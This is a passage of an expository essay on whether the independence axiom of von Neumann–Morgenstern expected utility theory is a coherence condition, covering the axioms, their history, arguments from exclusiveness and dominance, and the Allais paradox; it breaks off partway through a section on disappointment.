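# Is the independence axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern a coherence condition?

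## What do the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms say, and what is a coherence condition?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how a rational person chooses when the results of a choice are uncertain. It assigns each possible outcome a number, its utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability, and the best option is the one with the highest expected utility. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli put forward a theory of this form in 1738. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern (VNM) gave it a different foundation. They stated a few conditions, or axioms, on a person's preferences between gambles and proved that anyone who meets them chooses as if maximising expected utility. Moscati, in *The History and Methodology of Expected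 Utility*, calls this a "novel, preference-based version" of the theory. Together with Leonard Savage's later extension to cases where the probabilities are not given, it became the dominant economic model of individual decision-making.

Most of the debate since then has been about one axiom, independence. Roughly, a component that two gambles share should not affect which of them a person prefers. Defenders of the axiom often treat a violation as a kind of inconsistency, like preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Critics think independence expresses only one of several attitudes to risk that a sensible person might have. To judge between them, we need the exact axioms and a clear account of what inconsistency means here.

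### Lotteries and mixtures

An outcome is anything a person might end up with, such as $40, a broken leg or a trip abroad. A lottery, or gamble, is a list of possible outcomes and their probabilities, which add up to 1. A sure thing is a lottery with a single outcome of probability 1.

Two lotteries A and C can be combined into another lottery, the mixture pA + (1 − p)C, which yields A with probability p and otherwise C. The plus sign does not add the prizes together, since the mixture yields only one of the two lotteries. In an example from *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash 1950), Mr Smith faces a half-Buick, half-Cadillac prospect, which means that a coin toss decides which whole car he gets.

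If A is itself a gamble, we multiply the probability of getting A by the probability of each of A's outcomes. Let A be an even chance of $100 or nothing. Then an even chance of A or $40 is a 25% chance of $100, a 25% chance of nothing and a 50% chance of $40. Treating the two-stage gamble and its one-stage equivalent as the same object is an assumption, since a person might enjoy or dread the suspense of two draws. Most presentations build this assumption into the definition of a lottery, but the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes it a separate axiom called Reduction. Mathematicians also study the structure in the abstract. In *A note on mixture sets in decision theory*, Mongin (2001) treats "mixture sets" as the formal counterpart of sets of lotteries, and functions that preserve mixtures as the counterpart of utility.

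### The four axioms

A ≽ B means that the person judges A to be at least as good as B, A ≻ B means that they strictly prefer A to B, and A ~ B means that they are indifferent between the two. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson 2020) gives the standard list of four axioms.

*Completeness* requires that a person can compare any two lotteries, so for all A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. A graduate violates it if she cannot rank a career in law against one in music and does not regard them as equally good.

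*Transitivity* requires that, for all A, B and C, if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. For example, someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as water, must like tea at least as much as water.

*Continuity.* No lottery is infinitely better or worse than another. If A ≻ B and B ≻ C, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B and B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C. A person who prefers $100 to $1, and $1 to death, must accept a small enough risk of death to have $100 instead of $1.

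Under *independence*, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change your preference between them. For all A, B and C and every p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. Gustafsson illustrates this with a coin toss that sends you to one of two countries, Freedonia or Sylvania. If you would rather go to Freedonia with extra travel money than without it, you should prefer a toss that includes the money with the Freedonia trip to the same toss without it.

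The usual defence of independence, set out in Fishburn's *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory* (1988), treats the mixture pA + (1 − p)C as a two-stage lottery whose first stage settles whether you get A or C. It treats pB + (1 − p)C the same way. Both mixtures give you a 1 − p chance of C, and if you get C, you are equally well off whichever mixture you chose. The defence concludes that your preference between the mixtures ought to depend only on how you rank A against B. The dispute is about whether this conclusion is warranted.

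Several conditions of different strengths are called independence. The two-way version above comes from a 1949 paper by the statistician Herman Rubin. Most modern proofs use Niels Erik Jensen's 1967 version, which covers only strict preference: if A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C. The two are equivalent given suitable ordering and continuity conditions, as Fishburn and Wakker (1995) note in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*. Gustafsson also discusses a weaker condition, which forbids only reversal: if A ≻ B, the mixture with B must not be strictly better than the mixture with A. This condition is too weak to yield expected utility, even with the other three axioms. A sound argument against reversing preferences may therefore fail to establish the independence condition that the theorem needs.

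In 1953 Israel Herstein and John Milnor proved the theorem with a weaker independence axiom, which covers only indifference and only 50–50 mixtures: if A ~ B, then an even chance of A or C is exactly as good as an even chance of B or C. Fishburn explains that this was enough because they assumed a stronger form of continuity.

### The representation theorem

The theorem runs in both directions. A person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that for all lotteries A and B

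A ≽ B exactly when the sum of A(x)u(x) over all outcomes x is at least the sum of B(x)u(x),

where A(x) is the probability that A gives to x.

The proof shows where each axiom does its work. Suppose there is a best outcome b and a worst outcome w. For any lottery A, continuity, with help from the other axioms, guarantees exactly one probability, call it f(A), at which the person is indifferent between A and a gamble with chance f(A) of b and otherwise w. This simple gamble can stand in for A. By independence, a stand-in with a higher chance of b is better, and completeness and transitivity carry that comparison back to the original lotteries, so f ranks all lotteries correctly. Now take a mixture pA + (1 − p)B. Independence permits replacing A and B inside it by their stand-ins. Multiply out, and the overall chance of b is pf(A) + (1 − p)f(B). Hence

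f(pA + (1 − p)B) = pf(A) + (1 − p)f(B).

We can build any lottery with finitely many outcomes by mixing those outcomes step by step, so f of a lottery is the probability-weighted sum of f over its outcomes. Setting u(x) = f(x) completes the proof.

For example, let b be $100 and w be nothing, and suppose that a person is indifferent between $40 for certain and an even chance of $100 or nothing. Then u($100) = 1, u($0) = 0 and u($40) = 0.5. A gamble with a 30% chance of $100, a 40% chance of $40 and a 30% chance of nothing has an expected utility of 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, so the person must find it exactly as good as $40 for certain. Their indifference in the first comparison determines their preferences among all gambles over these three sums.

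The utility function is unique up to a choice of zero and unit. If u represents the person's preferences, so does au + b for any number b and any positive number a, and no other function does. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise differ in where zero lies and how big a degree is. So we can't use these numbers to call one outcome twice as good as another, but we can say that the step in utility from $0 to $40 is as large as the step from $40 to $100.

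Bernoulli took utility to be the subjective value of wealth, which a person could assess without thinking about risk, and he told people to maximise its expectation. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility instead summarises a person's choices between gambles. Fishburn stresses that the two functions agree on the order of outcomes but need not agree on anything else, so they can rank gambles quite differently.

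VNM's theory allows ordinary caution about money. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes someone who prefers a sure £100 to a 20% chance of £1,000, although the gamble is worth £200 on average. If £0, £100 and £1,000 have utilities of 0, 1 and 4, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.8, while the sure £100 has a utility of 1. Independence excludes a subtler kind of caution, which a picture can show.

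### Straight and parallel lines

The formula for expected utility multiplies each probability by a fixed number and adds the results. Economists therefore say that preference is linear in the probabilities. Moving one percentage point of probability from winning nothing to winning $100 improves a gamble by the same amount whether it raises the chance of $100 from 0 to 1%, from 50 to 51%, or from 99 to 100%.

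Take the three outcomes $0, $40 and $100 and draw a triangle. The horizontal axis gives p₁, the probability of the worst outcome; the vertical axis gives p₃, the probability of the best; the middle outcome has whatever remains, 1 − p₁ − p₃. Every lottery over the three sums is a point in the triangle. A sure $40 sits at the origin, a sure $100 at the top corner and certain nothing at the right-hand corner, so lotteries improve as one moves up and to the left. An indifference curve joins lotteries that a person finds equally good. For an expected utility maximiser, these are the points where

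p₁u₁ + (1 − p₁ − p₃)u₂ + p₃u₃ = k

for some constant k. Solving for p₃ gives

p₃ = (k − u₂)/(u₃ − u₂) + p₁(u₂ − u₁)/(u₃ − u₂).

This is a straight line with slope (u₂ − u₁)/(u₃ − u₂). The constant k does not appear in the slope, so all the lines are parallel. For the person with u($40) = 0.5, the slope is 1. For a more cautious person with u($40) = 0.8, it is 4. This person wants four extra percentage points of chance of $100 to make up for each extra point of chance of nothing. Caution can make the lines steeper, but they must all have the same slope.

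Mixing A and B with the same lottery C moves both points in the triangle towards C by the same proportion, so the segment between them gets shorter but keeps its direction. Someone who obeys independence therefore has the same preference along a given direction wherever the segment lies. In the Allais paradox, the two pairs of lotteries form parallel segments, and many people choose opposite ends of them.

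The other three axioms do not force the lines to be straight. A person could score each lottery by p₃ − p₁², the chance of the best outcome minus the square of the chance of the worst, and always prefer the higher score. Their preferences would be complete, transitive and continuous, and they would always welcome a shift of probability from a worse outcome to a better one, but their indifference curves would be parabolas. They would be indifferent between a sure $40 (score 0) and a gamble with a 50% chance of nothing, 25% of $40 and 25% of $100 (0.25 − 0.25, again 0). An even mixture of the two has a 25% chance of nothing and a 12.5% chance of $100. It scores 0.0625, so they would prefer it to the sure $40, although independence requires them to be indifferent.

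### The axiom that was missing from the book

Despite the importance of the independence axiom, von Neumann and Morgenstern did not list it in their book, either in 1944 or in the two later editions. Fishburn and Wakker have reconstructed how this omission happened.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern applied their axioms to what they called utilities, not to lotteries. These utilities are best read as indifference classes, where the class [A] contains every lottery that the person finds exactly as good as A. Von Neumann and Morgenstern then mixed the classes, treating p[A] + (1 − p)[C] as well defined. It is well defined only if the result does not depend on which member of each class one picks. So whenever A ~ A′, it must be that pA + (1 − p)C ~ pA′ + (1 − p)C, which is independence for indifference. Their proof was correct, but they had assumed this axiom implicitly by using that notation.

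VNM compared their procedure with the addition of masses in physics, which rests on a similar precondition. If two stones have the same mass, swapping one for the other on a loaded scale leaves the reading unchanged. Fishburn and Wakker object that physicists have established this by experiment, whereas research on choice under risk gives ample reason to doubt the equivalent claim about gambles.

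The gap caused confusion for some years. Milton Friedman and Savage claimed in 1948 that conditions weaker than independence were enough for expected utility, and Savage gave up the claim in 1950 after Paul Samuelson corrected him by letter. Norman Dalkey had explained the gap in 1949, pointing out that VNM's utilities, read as indifference classes, required a further axiom, but hardly anyone noticed. Edmond Malinvaud published the explanation in 1952.

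The independence axiom first appeared in print in April 1950, in two articles in the same issue of *Econometrica*. The economist Jacob Marschak made it the fourth postulate of rational choice in *Rational Behavior, Uncertain Prospects, and Measurable Utility* (1950), and John Nash included it among the preliminaries to his theory of bargaining. Neither claimed the axiom as a discovery. Bleichrodt, Li and colleagues argue from letters and conversations in *Nash was a first to axiomatize expected utility* (2016) that Nash probably reached it without help from Marschak's circle. Wakker, who met Nash in 1998, reports in *Background Material for John Nash's Independent Discovery of Independence* (2015) that Nash had supposed the axiom was already known when he wrote it down.

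Two assumptions later, Nash's article also states a condition that economists now call independence of irrelevant alternatives, and online discussions of the VNM theorem often confuse it with VNM independence. It requires that if two bargainers would settle on a certain deal from a wide range, they settle on the same deal from any narrower range that still includes it. Similarly, a single chooser who would order the chicken from a menu of chicken, fish and steak should not switch to fish on hearing that the steak has run out. VNM independence concerns the other possible outcomes within a single gamble, not the other options on the menu. The person who scores lotteries by p₃ − p₁² and always picks the highest score violates VNM independence but satisfies the menu condition, because removing a lower-scoring option never changes their pick.

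### Three meanings of "coherence condition"

One can write down that person's whole ranking without contradiction, so if the ranking is incoherent, the fault is not a logical one. People who call an axiom a coherence condition have meant at least three things other than logical consistency.

In one sense, an axiom is a coherence condition if violating it is self-defeating, meaning that it makes a person do worse by their own preferences, whatever those preferences are. The standard example is the money pump, in which someone with circular preferences pays for a series of trades that ends where it began. A taste for eating gravel may be bad for you, but that doesn't make it incoherent in this sense, because the loss has to be a loss by the person's own standard. Gustafsson describes the usual defence of independence as an attempt to show that in some sequence of choices a violator "would be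 forced to act against their own preference". We can check such a claim by drawing the sequence, asking what the person would do at each step, and seeing which further assumptions the argument needs. This is the main sense of "coherence condition" and the one that makes the dispute over independence worth having.

In a second sense, a coherence condition is a self-evident axiom, one that anyone who understands it and thinks it over will accept. The philosopher Patrick Suppes had something like this in mind in *The Role of Subjective Probability and Utility in Decision-Making* (1956), where he picked out "pure" rationality axioms that any rational, reflective person should satisfy. In *Some open problems in the foundations of subjective probability* he described the pure axioms as holding anywhere and at any time. His own theory, which derives probabilities from preferences as Savage's does,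 contains a version of independence for 50–50 mixtures. He called it an obvious substitution property and classed it as a pure axiom. This gives readers who don't find the property obvious little reason to accept it.

Lastly, some axioms are included because the mathematics needs them. Suppes called these structure axioms. In his example, a bread distributor must order 700, 800 or 900 loaves before he knows whether it will rain. One of Suppes's axioms requires that between any two available decisions there be a third whose result is halfway between theirs, whether or not it rains. The distributor has no such option. Suppes was reluctant to call him irrational for having too few choices, and preferred to conclude that the theory did not apply to his situation. Fishburn similarly describes continuity as "more a concession to our system of real numbers" than an intuitive idea of rationality,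 though he grants it some common sense. The boundary between structure axioms and rationality axioms is not sharp. Suppes classed his own continuity-like axiom as a rationality axiom, but added that without the halfway axiom he would have had to call it structural.

An axiom can be a coherence condition in one of these senses but not another. It might seem obvious to everybody even though people who violate it never lose by doing so, or seem optional even though nobody can violate it without risking a loss. Calling all four VNM axioms "coherence axioms" hides the possibility that the term applies to them in different senses, or does not apply to some of them at all.

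The theorem does not settle whether independence is a coherence condition. It establishes that the axioms hold exactly when a utility function of the right kind exists, so the person with the parabolas has no such function. This does not show that they have lost or overlooked anything, and someone who rejects independence can accept the whole proof. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out, one must still explain why the axioms are requirements of rationality before concluding from the theorem that rational people maximise expected utility.

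## Does independence follow from the fact that only one outcome can occur?

The usual defence of independence rests on the fact that only one of a gamble's possible outcomes will happen. This mattered to economists in the 1940s because they knew that the value of one good often depends on what else a person has. A left shoe is worth more to someone who owns the matching right shoe (complementarity), and a pear is worth less to someone with plenty of apples (substitutability). So we can't generally value a basket of goods by valuing each item separately and adding up the results. Yet expected utility treats the outcomes of a lottery this way. According to the exclusiveness argument, this is safe because nobody can receive two outcomes of the same lottery together, as they could two shoes.

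Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that the two alternatives in a mixture are "mutually exclusive, so that no possibility of complementarity and the like exists". They used this point, Fishburn and Wakker explain, to justify a pair of conditions weaker than independence, and not to defend independence itself, which was already implicit in their notation. Together, the two conditions require that if A is better than B, any mixture of the two is worse than A and better than B. Economists now call this property betweenness. It makes a person's indifference curves straight but not necessarily parallel.

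Dalkey and Marschak repeated the exclusiveness argument in 1949 and 1951, but the 1952 version by Samuelson, who had opposed the independence axiom two years earlier, drew the most attention.

### The letters of 1950

*How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory* (Moscati 2016) reports that Samuelson wrote three papers critical of the theory between mid-April and early May 1950, then debated it by letter with Savage, Friedman and Marschak from May to September. According to *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017), a blog post summarising Moscati's article, Samuelson initially considered the theory only a convenient approximation, like the assumption that people discount the future at a constant rate. Friedman and Savage had tried to explain why the same people buy both insurance and lottery tickets by using a suitably curved utility function for money. Samuelson replied that "there's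 as much to be learned about gambling from Dostoyevsky as from Pascal".

While Samuelson was convincing Savage that the theorem needed independence at full strength, Savage was convincing Samuelson that independence was a good rule to follow. According to Fishburn and Wakker, Savage first succeeded with a book-making argument, which tries to show that anyone who violates the axiom will accept a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. That summer Samuelson found the argument from exclusiveness and thought it more convincing. He later wrote that "much brooding over the magic words 'mutually-exclusive'" had won him over. He named the axiom "strong independence", probably after a condition in his earlier work on consumers, under which the values of separate goods do add up.

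*Samuelson & Expected Utility* puts the turning point elsewhere, in one sentence of a letter from Savage. Savage wrote that if action I never has a better consequence than action II, and II has a better one in some possible event, then "any sane preferer would prefer II to I". Samuelson may well have needed both this sentence and his own brooding, but they are different arguments, and Savage's sentence, read literally, doesn't mention independence.

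Moscati finds that the exchange also led Savage to revise his reasons for supporting the theory. In 1948 he and Friedman had offered expected utility as a hypothesis about how people actually behave. By May 1952, at a conference on risk in Paris, he was presenting his axioms as principles that nobody would deliberately violate (Mongin 2019, *The Allais paradox*, citing the proceedings).

### What exclusiveness rules out

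Samuelson gave the usual two-stage defence of independence at the same conference. He argued that since C is equally likely under both mixtures, the choice between them should depend only on how A ranks against B.

Exclusiveness supports part of the argument. If C happens, A doesn't, so A can't make C more or less enjoyable the way a right shoe makes a left one more useful. But the argument also assumes that the mixture's value comes from its branches taken one at a time. A person might care about a feature of the lottery as a whole, such as its spread, its worst case or the total chance of ending up with nothing, and a lottery has these features even though only one of its outcomes can occur.

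The person who scores lotteries over $0, $40 and $100 by p₃ − p₁², the chance of $100 minus the square of the chance of nothing, violates both independence and betweenness. Gamble G has a 50% chance of nothing, a 26% chance of $40 and a 24% chance of $100. It scores 0.24 − 0.25 = −0.01, so the person prefers a sure $40, which scores 0. But a coin toss between $40 and G has a 25% chance of nothing and a 12% chance of $100. It scores 0.12 − 0.0625 = 0.0575, so the person prefers it to the sure $40.

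No outcome has affected the worth of another. The toss halves both the chance of $100 and the chance of nothing in G, which halves the benefit but cuts the penalty to a quarter. The person minds each extra point of risk more when the risk is already high, and the $40 branch matters because it lowers the total risk of getting nothing. Even if this is a foolish way to assess gambles, it doesn't rest on the mistake of treating exclusive outcomes as if they occurred together.

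The forum post *On The Independence Axiom* states the objection well by describing the chooser as "one agent facing the total distribution" instead of a group of sub-agents with a branch each. The post also argues that if C is a large safety net, a person can take more risk in the other branch, but Samuelson has a good answer to this. The person receives C only if they get neither A nor B, so C can't help them if they lose in the other branch. The critic has to appeal to the shape of the whole distribution instead.

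### Before and after the first stage

At the Paris conference, only Allais, the French economist who became the theory's best-known critic, remarked that Samuelson had turned a single choice into a sequence. The person has to rank two mixtures before anything is settled. Samuelson infers that ranking from how they would rank A and B once the C branch has been ruled out. Allais objected that this later comparison leaves out "an essential component", the way the prospects combine. Before anything is settled, C might complement A better than it complements B, making a better overall gamble.

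Two later critics developed this objection. The philosopher Edward McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), has the person assess the complete plan before any uncertainty is resolved and then carry it out, even if some step looks poor when taken alone. *On The Independence Axiom* explains that such a person may choose B partway through, even though A now looks better, because B was part of the best overall plan. Some supporters of expected utility derive independence from principles about choices made in stages. Mongin reports that the economist Mark Machina replied to them in 1989 that not all of these principles are sound, and adds that, with some generosity, one can read Allais's remark as a forerunner of Machina's argument.

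The best reply is to consider each possible result of the first stage. Suppose you prefer A to B but choose the mixture of B and C over the same mixture of A and C. If C comes up, your choice made no difference; otherwise, you have B and would rather have A. You knew when you chose that no result of the first stage would make you glad of your choice.

That is an uncomfortable position, which supports independence more than the comparison with shoes does. But here we are judging the choice by the preferences the person has after the first stage, considering only what can still happen. A critic who follows McClennen will say that the person should have acted on their preference between whole mixtures. To reject this answer we need separability, the rule that a choice made partway through depends only on what can still happen, and this rule doesn't follow from the fact that only one outcome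 can occur.

### Where the shared outcome falls

Mongin raises a different difficulty. A lottery specifies how probable each outcome is, but not which event brings it about. Samuelson's argument assumes that the same event leads to C in both mixtures. Consider a spinner with ten equally likely numbers, and two mixtures that each give a 50% chance of C:

| | 1–4 | 5 | 6 | 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
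| Mixture with A | A | C | A | C |
| Mixture with B | B | B | C | C |

The probabilities are as Samuelson requires, but the person gets C under both options only on numbers 7 to 10. On 5 they get C or B depending on their choice, and on 6 they get A or C. C therefore now makes a difference to the comparison. Mongin accuses Samuelson of picking an "all-too-convenient" arrangement.

A defender can answer that the arrangement doesn't matter to a person who cares only about how likely each outcome is. For that person, every spinner that gives a 50% chance of A and a 50% chance of C is equally good. We can therefore move C to the same numbers in both mixtures, compare them, and apply the result to the original mixtures. Fishburn and Wakker show that, if only probabilities matter and the usual ordering and continuity conditions hold, independence is equivalent to Savage's sure-thing principle,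 which is stated for events.

I think this answer succeeds against anyone who accepts VNM's framework, which treats gambles with the same probabilities as the same object. But it shows that the argument from exclusiveness also needs this assumption. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) suggests that the dispute between Allais and Savage could shift from independence to this assumption and to transitivity.

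### Why independence is stronger than dominance

In his letter, Savage appealed to dominance, which is much harder to reject than independence. One option dominates another statewise if it gives a better result in every possible state of the world. Savage's version also allows ties, as long as the option is better in some possible state. When only probabilities are given, as with lotteries, the counterpart is stochastic dominance. Lottery A stochastically dominates lottery B if, for every outcome, A is at least as likely as B to do at least that well, and for some outcome A is more likely to.

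Independence includes this principle as a special case. Suppose A and B are sure outcomes and A is better. Then pA + (1 − p)C differs from pB + (1 − p)C only by having the better outcome in place of the worse one, so the person should prefer the first lottery. Repeated swaps of this kind take us from any lottery to any other that stochastically dominates it. So a person with transitive preferences who obeys independence whenever A and B are sure outcomes also respects stochastic dominance.

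Respecting stochastic dominance doesn't imply independence, because independence also applies when A and B are themselves lotteries. The person who scores lotteries by p₃ − p₁² never prefers a dominated lottery but violates independence. According to Mongin, Allais defined a rational person as one who can rank their options, uses objective probabilities where these exist, and respects stochastic dominance. Allais rightly held that expected utility doesn't follow from this definition. Mongin thinks that Friedman and Savage confused dominance with independence in 1948.

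Savage's sentence has two readings that are easy to confuse, depending on what counts as a "consequence." In the coin toss example, a person who prefers $40 to G chooses between a sure $40 and a toss that gives $40 on heads and G on tails. If a ticket for G counts as a consequence, the sure $40 dominates the toss, and no sane person would take the toss. If only the final sum of money counts, neither option dominates, because G might pay $100.

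Savage's sentence is compelling when the consequences are final. Replacing $40 with $100 in one branch improves the whole prospect, whatever a person thinks about risk. But replacing $40 with G raises both the chance of $100 and the chance of nothing. Unless independence is assumed, whether that trade is worth making may depend on how much risk the rest of the prospect carries. Counting lottery tickets as consequences therefore assumes the disputed part of the axiom. The same objection applies to informal cases such as Savage's businessman, who would buy a property whichever party won the election and so should buy it now.

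### Fallenstein's comparison with evidence

In *Why you must maximize expected utility*, Fallenstein (2012) defends independence by comparing it with a rule about belief. In one example, a host will toss a fair coin and invites you to bet on it. You get $10,000 for a correct bet on heads, $100 for a correct bet on tails, and $1 for a wrong bet. There is a 3% chance that the host has been called away, in which case you will receive a book whatever you bet. You would bet on heads if you knew that the host was still there, and you wouldn't care how you bet if you knew that the host had gone, so you should bet on heads.

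The rule about belief is that you can't expect evidence to push your view in a particular direction. If E is the result of an experiment and H a hypothesis, then

P(H) = P(E)P(H given E) + P(not E)P(H given not E).

Before an experiment with two possible results, your probability is a weighted average of the probabilities you might have afterwards, so if one result would raise it, the other must lower it. Fallenstein proposes the same for the attractiveness of an action. If one result would make the action look better than it does now, and the other would make it look no worse, you should already think better of it.

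The person with the squared penalty breaks the mirror image of this rule. They rate the coin toss between $40 and G at 0.0575. Heads gives them $40, which they rate at 0, and tails gives them G, which they rate at −0.01, so they will rate their prospects lower after the toss however the coin lands. If a scientist's confidence in a hypothesis were certain to fall after the next experiment, we would tell her to lower it now.

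For probabilities, though, the rule is a theorem. A similar rule holds for preferences only if the value of a lottery depends on the values of its branches in the same way, and the critic denies that it does. The person in the example is not wrong about any probability. They rate a 25% chance of getting nothing before the toss and a 0% or 50% chance after it, and their scoring rule treats those risks differently.

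Fallenstein also claims too much by calling the rule equivalent to independence. As worded, the rule compares one action now with the same action after some news, and betweenness is enough to satisfy it. Suppose someone scores lotteries by (0.6p₂ + p₃)/(1 + p₁), where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the chances of nothing, $40 and $100. The score of a mixture always lies between the scores of its two parts, or equals both if they are the same, so no experiment can raise the score under every result or lower it under every result. This person prefers a sure $40 (0.6) to a 70% chance of $100 (about 0.54). But if both prizes become ten times less likely, with nothing otherwise, they prefer a 7% chance of $100 (about 0.036) to a 10% chance of $40 (about 0.032), which violates independence. To exclude this reversal, Fallenstein needs to compare two actions, as the post's formal statement of the axiom does.

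The post has another reply to people who care about whole distributions. A parent with one old car and two children might be indifferent about which child gets it, yet prefer to toss a coin. Independence seems to forbid this, because if it doesn't matter which child gets the car, a coin toss must be exactly as good as giving it to either child for certain. Fallenstein asks whether the parent would be just as happy to let a crazy old kindergarten teacher decide, if that also gave each child a 50% chance. If not, the parent cares about more than the probabilities. The remedy is to include whatever else the parent cares about in the outcomes, so that "my younger child got the car after a coin toss" differs from "I gave my younger child the car".

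This deals well with fairness, because a fair toss is something that happens in the world. It is less convincing for someone who dislikes a large overall chance of ending up with nothing. Fallenstein holds that if you want to steer towards a probability distribution rather than an outcome, "something has gone terribly wrong", but that is the point in dispute. Writing the concern into the outcomes doesn't help either. Winning $100 at a 25% risk of nothing would then be a different outcome from winning $100 at a 50% risk, and if we allow such fine distinctions, independence no longer rules out any pattern of choices between gambles for money.

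## Is the Allais pattern a counterexample to independence?

The best-known objection to independence comes from a pair of choices that Allais published in 1953. Many people choose in a way that no expected utility maximiser could, whatever their utility for money, and Allais thought these people might be perfectly rational.

### The four gambles

Gustafsson states the problem in dollars, where Allais used prizes of 100 million and 500 million francs. A single draw has three possible results, with chances of 1%, 10% and 89%, and the gambles pay as follows:

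| | 1% | 10% | 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

You choose between gambles 1 and 2 and, separately, between gambles 3 and 4. Many people prefer gamble 1, because they don't want to give up a sure million for a gamble that might leave them with nothing. In the second pair they will probably get nothing anyway, so they prefer gamble 4, which offers a prize five times as large as gamble 3's at almost the same odds. Someone who prefers 1 to 2 and 4 to 3 has Allais preferences.

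If an expected utility maximiser prefers gamble 1 to gamble 2, then

u($1M) > 0.01u($0) + 0.10u($5M) + 0.89u($1M).

Subtracting 0.89u($1M) from both sides leaves

0.11u($1M) > 0.10u($5M) + 0.01u($0).

A preference for gamble 4 over gamble 3 requires

0.90u($0) + 0.10u($5M) > 0.11u($1M) + 0.89u($0),

and subtracting 0.89u($0) leaves

0.10u($5M) + 0.01u($0) > 0.11u($1M).

This is the reverse of the first result, so no utility function fits both choices. Ordinary caution about money doesn't explain the pattern, because a person who gets little from the extra four million should take gambles 1 and 3, and a person who gets a lot from it should take gambles 2 and 4.

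The two pairs differ only in the 89% column, where both options pay $1 million in the first pair and nothing in the second. Let M be a sure $1 million, and let R be a 10/11 chance of $5 million and otherwise nothing. Gamble 1 gives an 11% chance of M, gamble 2 gives an 11% chance of R, and both pay $1 million otherwise. Gambles 3 and 4 are the same as 1 and 2, except that they pay nothing otherwise. By independence, the person's preference within each pair must match their preference between M and R.

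Gustafsson points out that Allais preferences don't determine how the person ranks M against R. If they prefer M, their choice of gamble 4 violates the axiom, and if they prefer R, their choice of gamble 1 does. If they are indifferent, both choices violate the two-way version of independence, though neither directly violates Jensen's strict-preference version. So even someone who is sure that Allais preferences are a mistake can't tell from the pattern alone which choice was mistaken.

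In the triangle diagram, with $0, $1 million and $5 million as the outcomes, moving from gamble 1 to gamble 2 raises the probability of $0 by one percentage point and the probability of $5 million by ten. Moving from gamble 3 to gamble 4 changes the probabilities by the same amounts. Allais preferences therefore require indifference curves with a slope above 10 near the sure $1 million and below 10 near a sure $0, but independence requires the same slope everywhere.

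A related pattern, the common-ratio effect, comes from scaling down both chances of winning by the same factor. The person in the previous section showed it by preferring a sure $40 to a 70% chance of $100, but a 7% chance of $100 to a 10% chance of $40. With u($0) = 0, the first choice requires u($40) > 0.7u($100), and the second requires 0.1u($40) < 0.07u($100). Dividing the first inequality by ten gives 0.1u($40) > 0.07u($100), which contradicts the second. The shared component here is the 90% chance of nothing added to both options.

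Neither pattern needs enormous prizes in principle. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a version of Allais's problem with an urn of 80 red balls, 19 green and one blue. The first choice is between a sure £1,000 and a gamble that pays £1,000 on red, £1,200 on green and nothing on blue. In the second, red pays nothing under either option, so the choice is between a 20% chance of £1,000 and a 19% chance of £1,200. In practice, prize size seems to matter. *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet* (Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan, 2023) cites experiments in which the pattern need not appear when the sums are small.

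### Allais's rational man

Since the late 1970s, economists have mostly used these choices as experimental evidence that expected utility theory describes people badly. Mongin argues that Allais's subject in 1953 was the "rational man", not the "real man". On this reading, Allais was arguing that a rational person may choose gambles 1 and 4, so a theory that forbids this is wrong about rationality.

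Allais thought rationality required only that a person's aims not contradict one another and that the person use suitable means to pursue them. He thought this led to the definition in the previous section, which Allais preferences satisfy. In particular, neither option in either pair stochastically dominates the other, because gambles 2 and 4 each offer a chance of $5 million but a higher risk of winning nothing than the alternative.

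Allais also explained why a sensible person might choose this way. He thought that expected utility theory was wrong to rank gambles only by their average utility, because how widely the possible utilities spread around that average mattered too. He also thought that a prudent person would value security most when certainty was available. Refusing gamble 2 eliminates the risk of ending up with nothing, while refusing gamble 4 only reduces it from 90% to 89%.

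Mongin reads Allais as more interested in whether a person is rational than in whether a particular choice is. If careful, clear-headed people chose gambles 1 and 4, Allais took that as a reason to think the choices were rational. But careful people sometimes make mistakes, and Savage, who had made these choices himself, later decided that he had been wrong.

Kendiukhov (2026) defends Allais preferences in a LessWrong post, *On Independence Axiom*. He argues, much as Allais did, that the sure million is a guaranteed floor, and that a person who has a floor to lose should choose differently from one who will probably get nothing anyway. He also uses the safety-net argument from the previous section, that people can take more risk in one branch when the shared outcome is generous. A commenter replied that this argument supports the opposite of the Allais pattern. People choose the safer option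 in the first pair, where the shared outcome is $1 million, and take the risk in the second, where it is nothing. Someone who followed the safety-net advice would, if anything, choose gambles 2 and 3.

The argument about a floor doesn't have this problem, since it concerns the whole gamble rather than the effect of the 89% branch on the others. It still needs an explanation of why someone should care so much about the last percentage point of risk. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* replies that there is "nothing incoherent about a desire for predictability", and that a general theory of how beliefs and desires relate to choice shouldn't forbid such a desire. This seems right so far, in the main sense of coherence. A person who takes gambles 1 and 4 gets the option they prefer each time, and the two choices don't show that they do worse by their own preferences.

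### Disappointment as part of the outcome

Many defenders of independence agree that Allais preferences can be rational but deny that they violate the axiom. The table records only money, and people also care about other things. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests that if you won nothing despite a 99% chance of winning at least £1,000, you would end up with "£0 and considerable frustration". If you won nothing when the chance of that was 81%, you would end up with £0 and only a little frustration.

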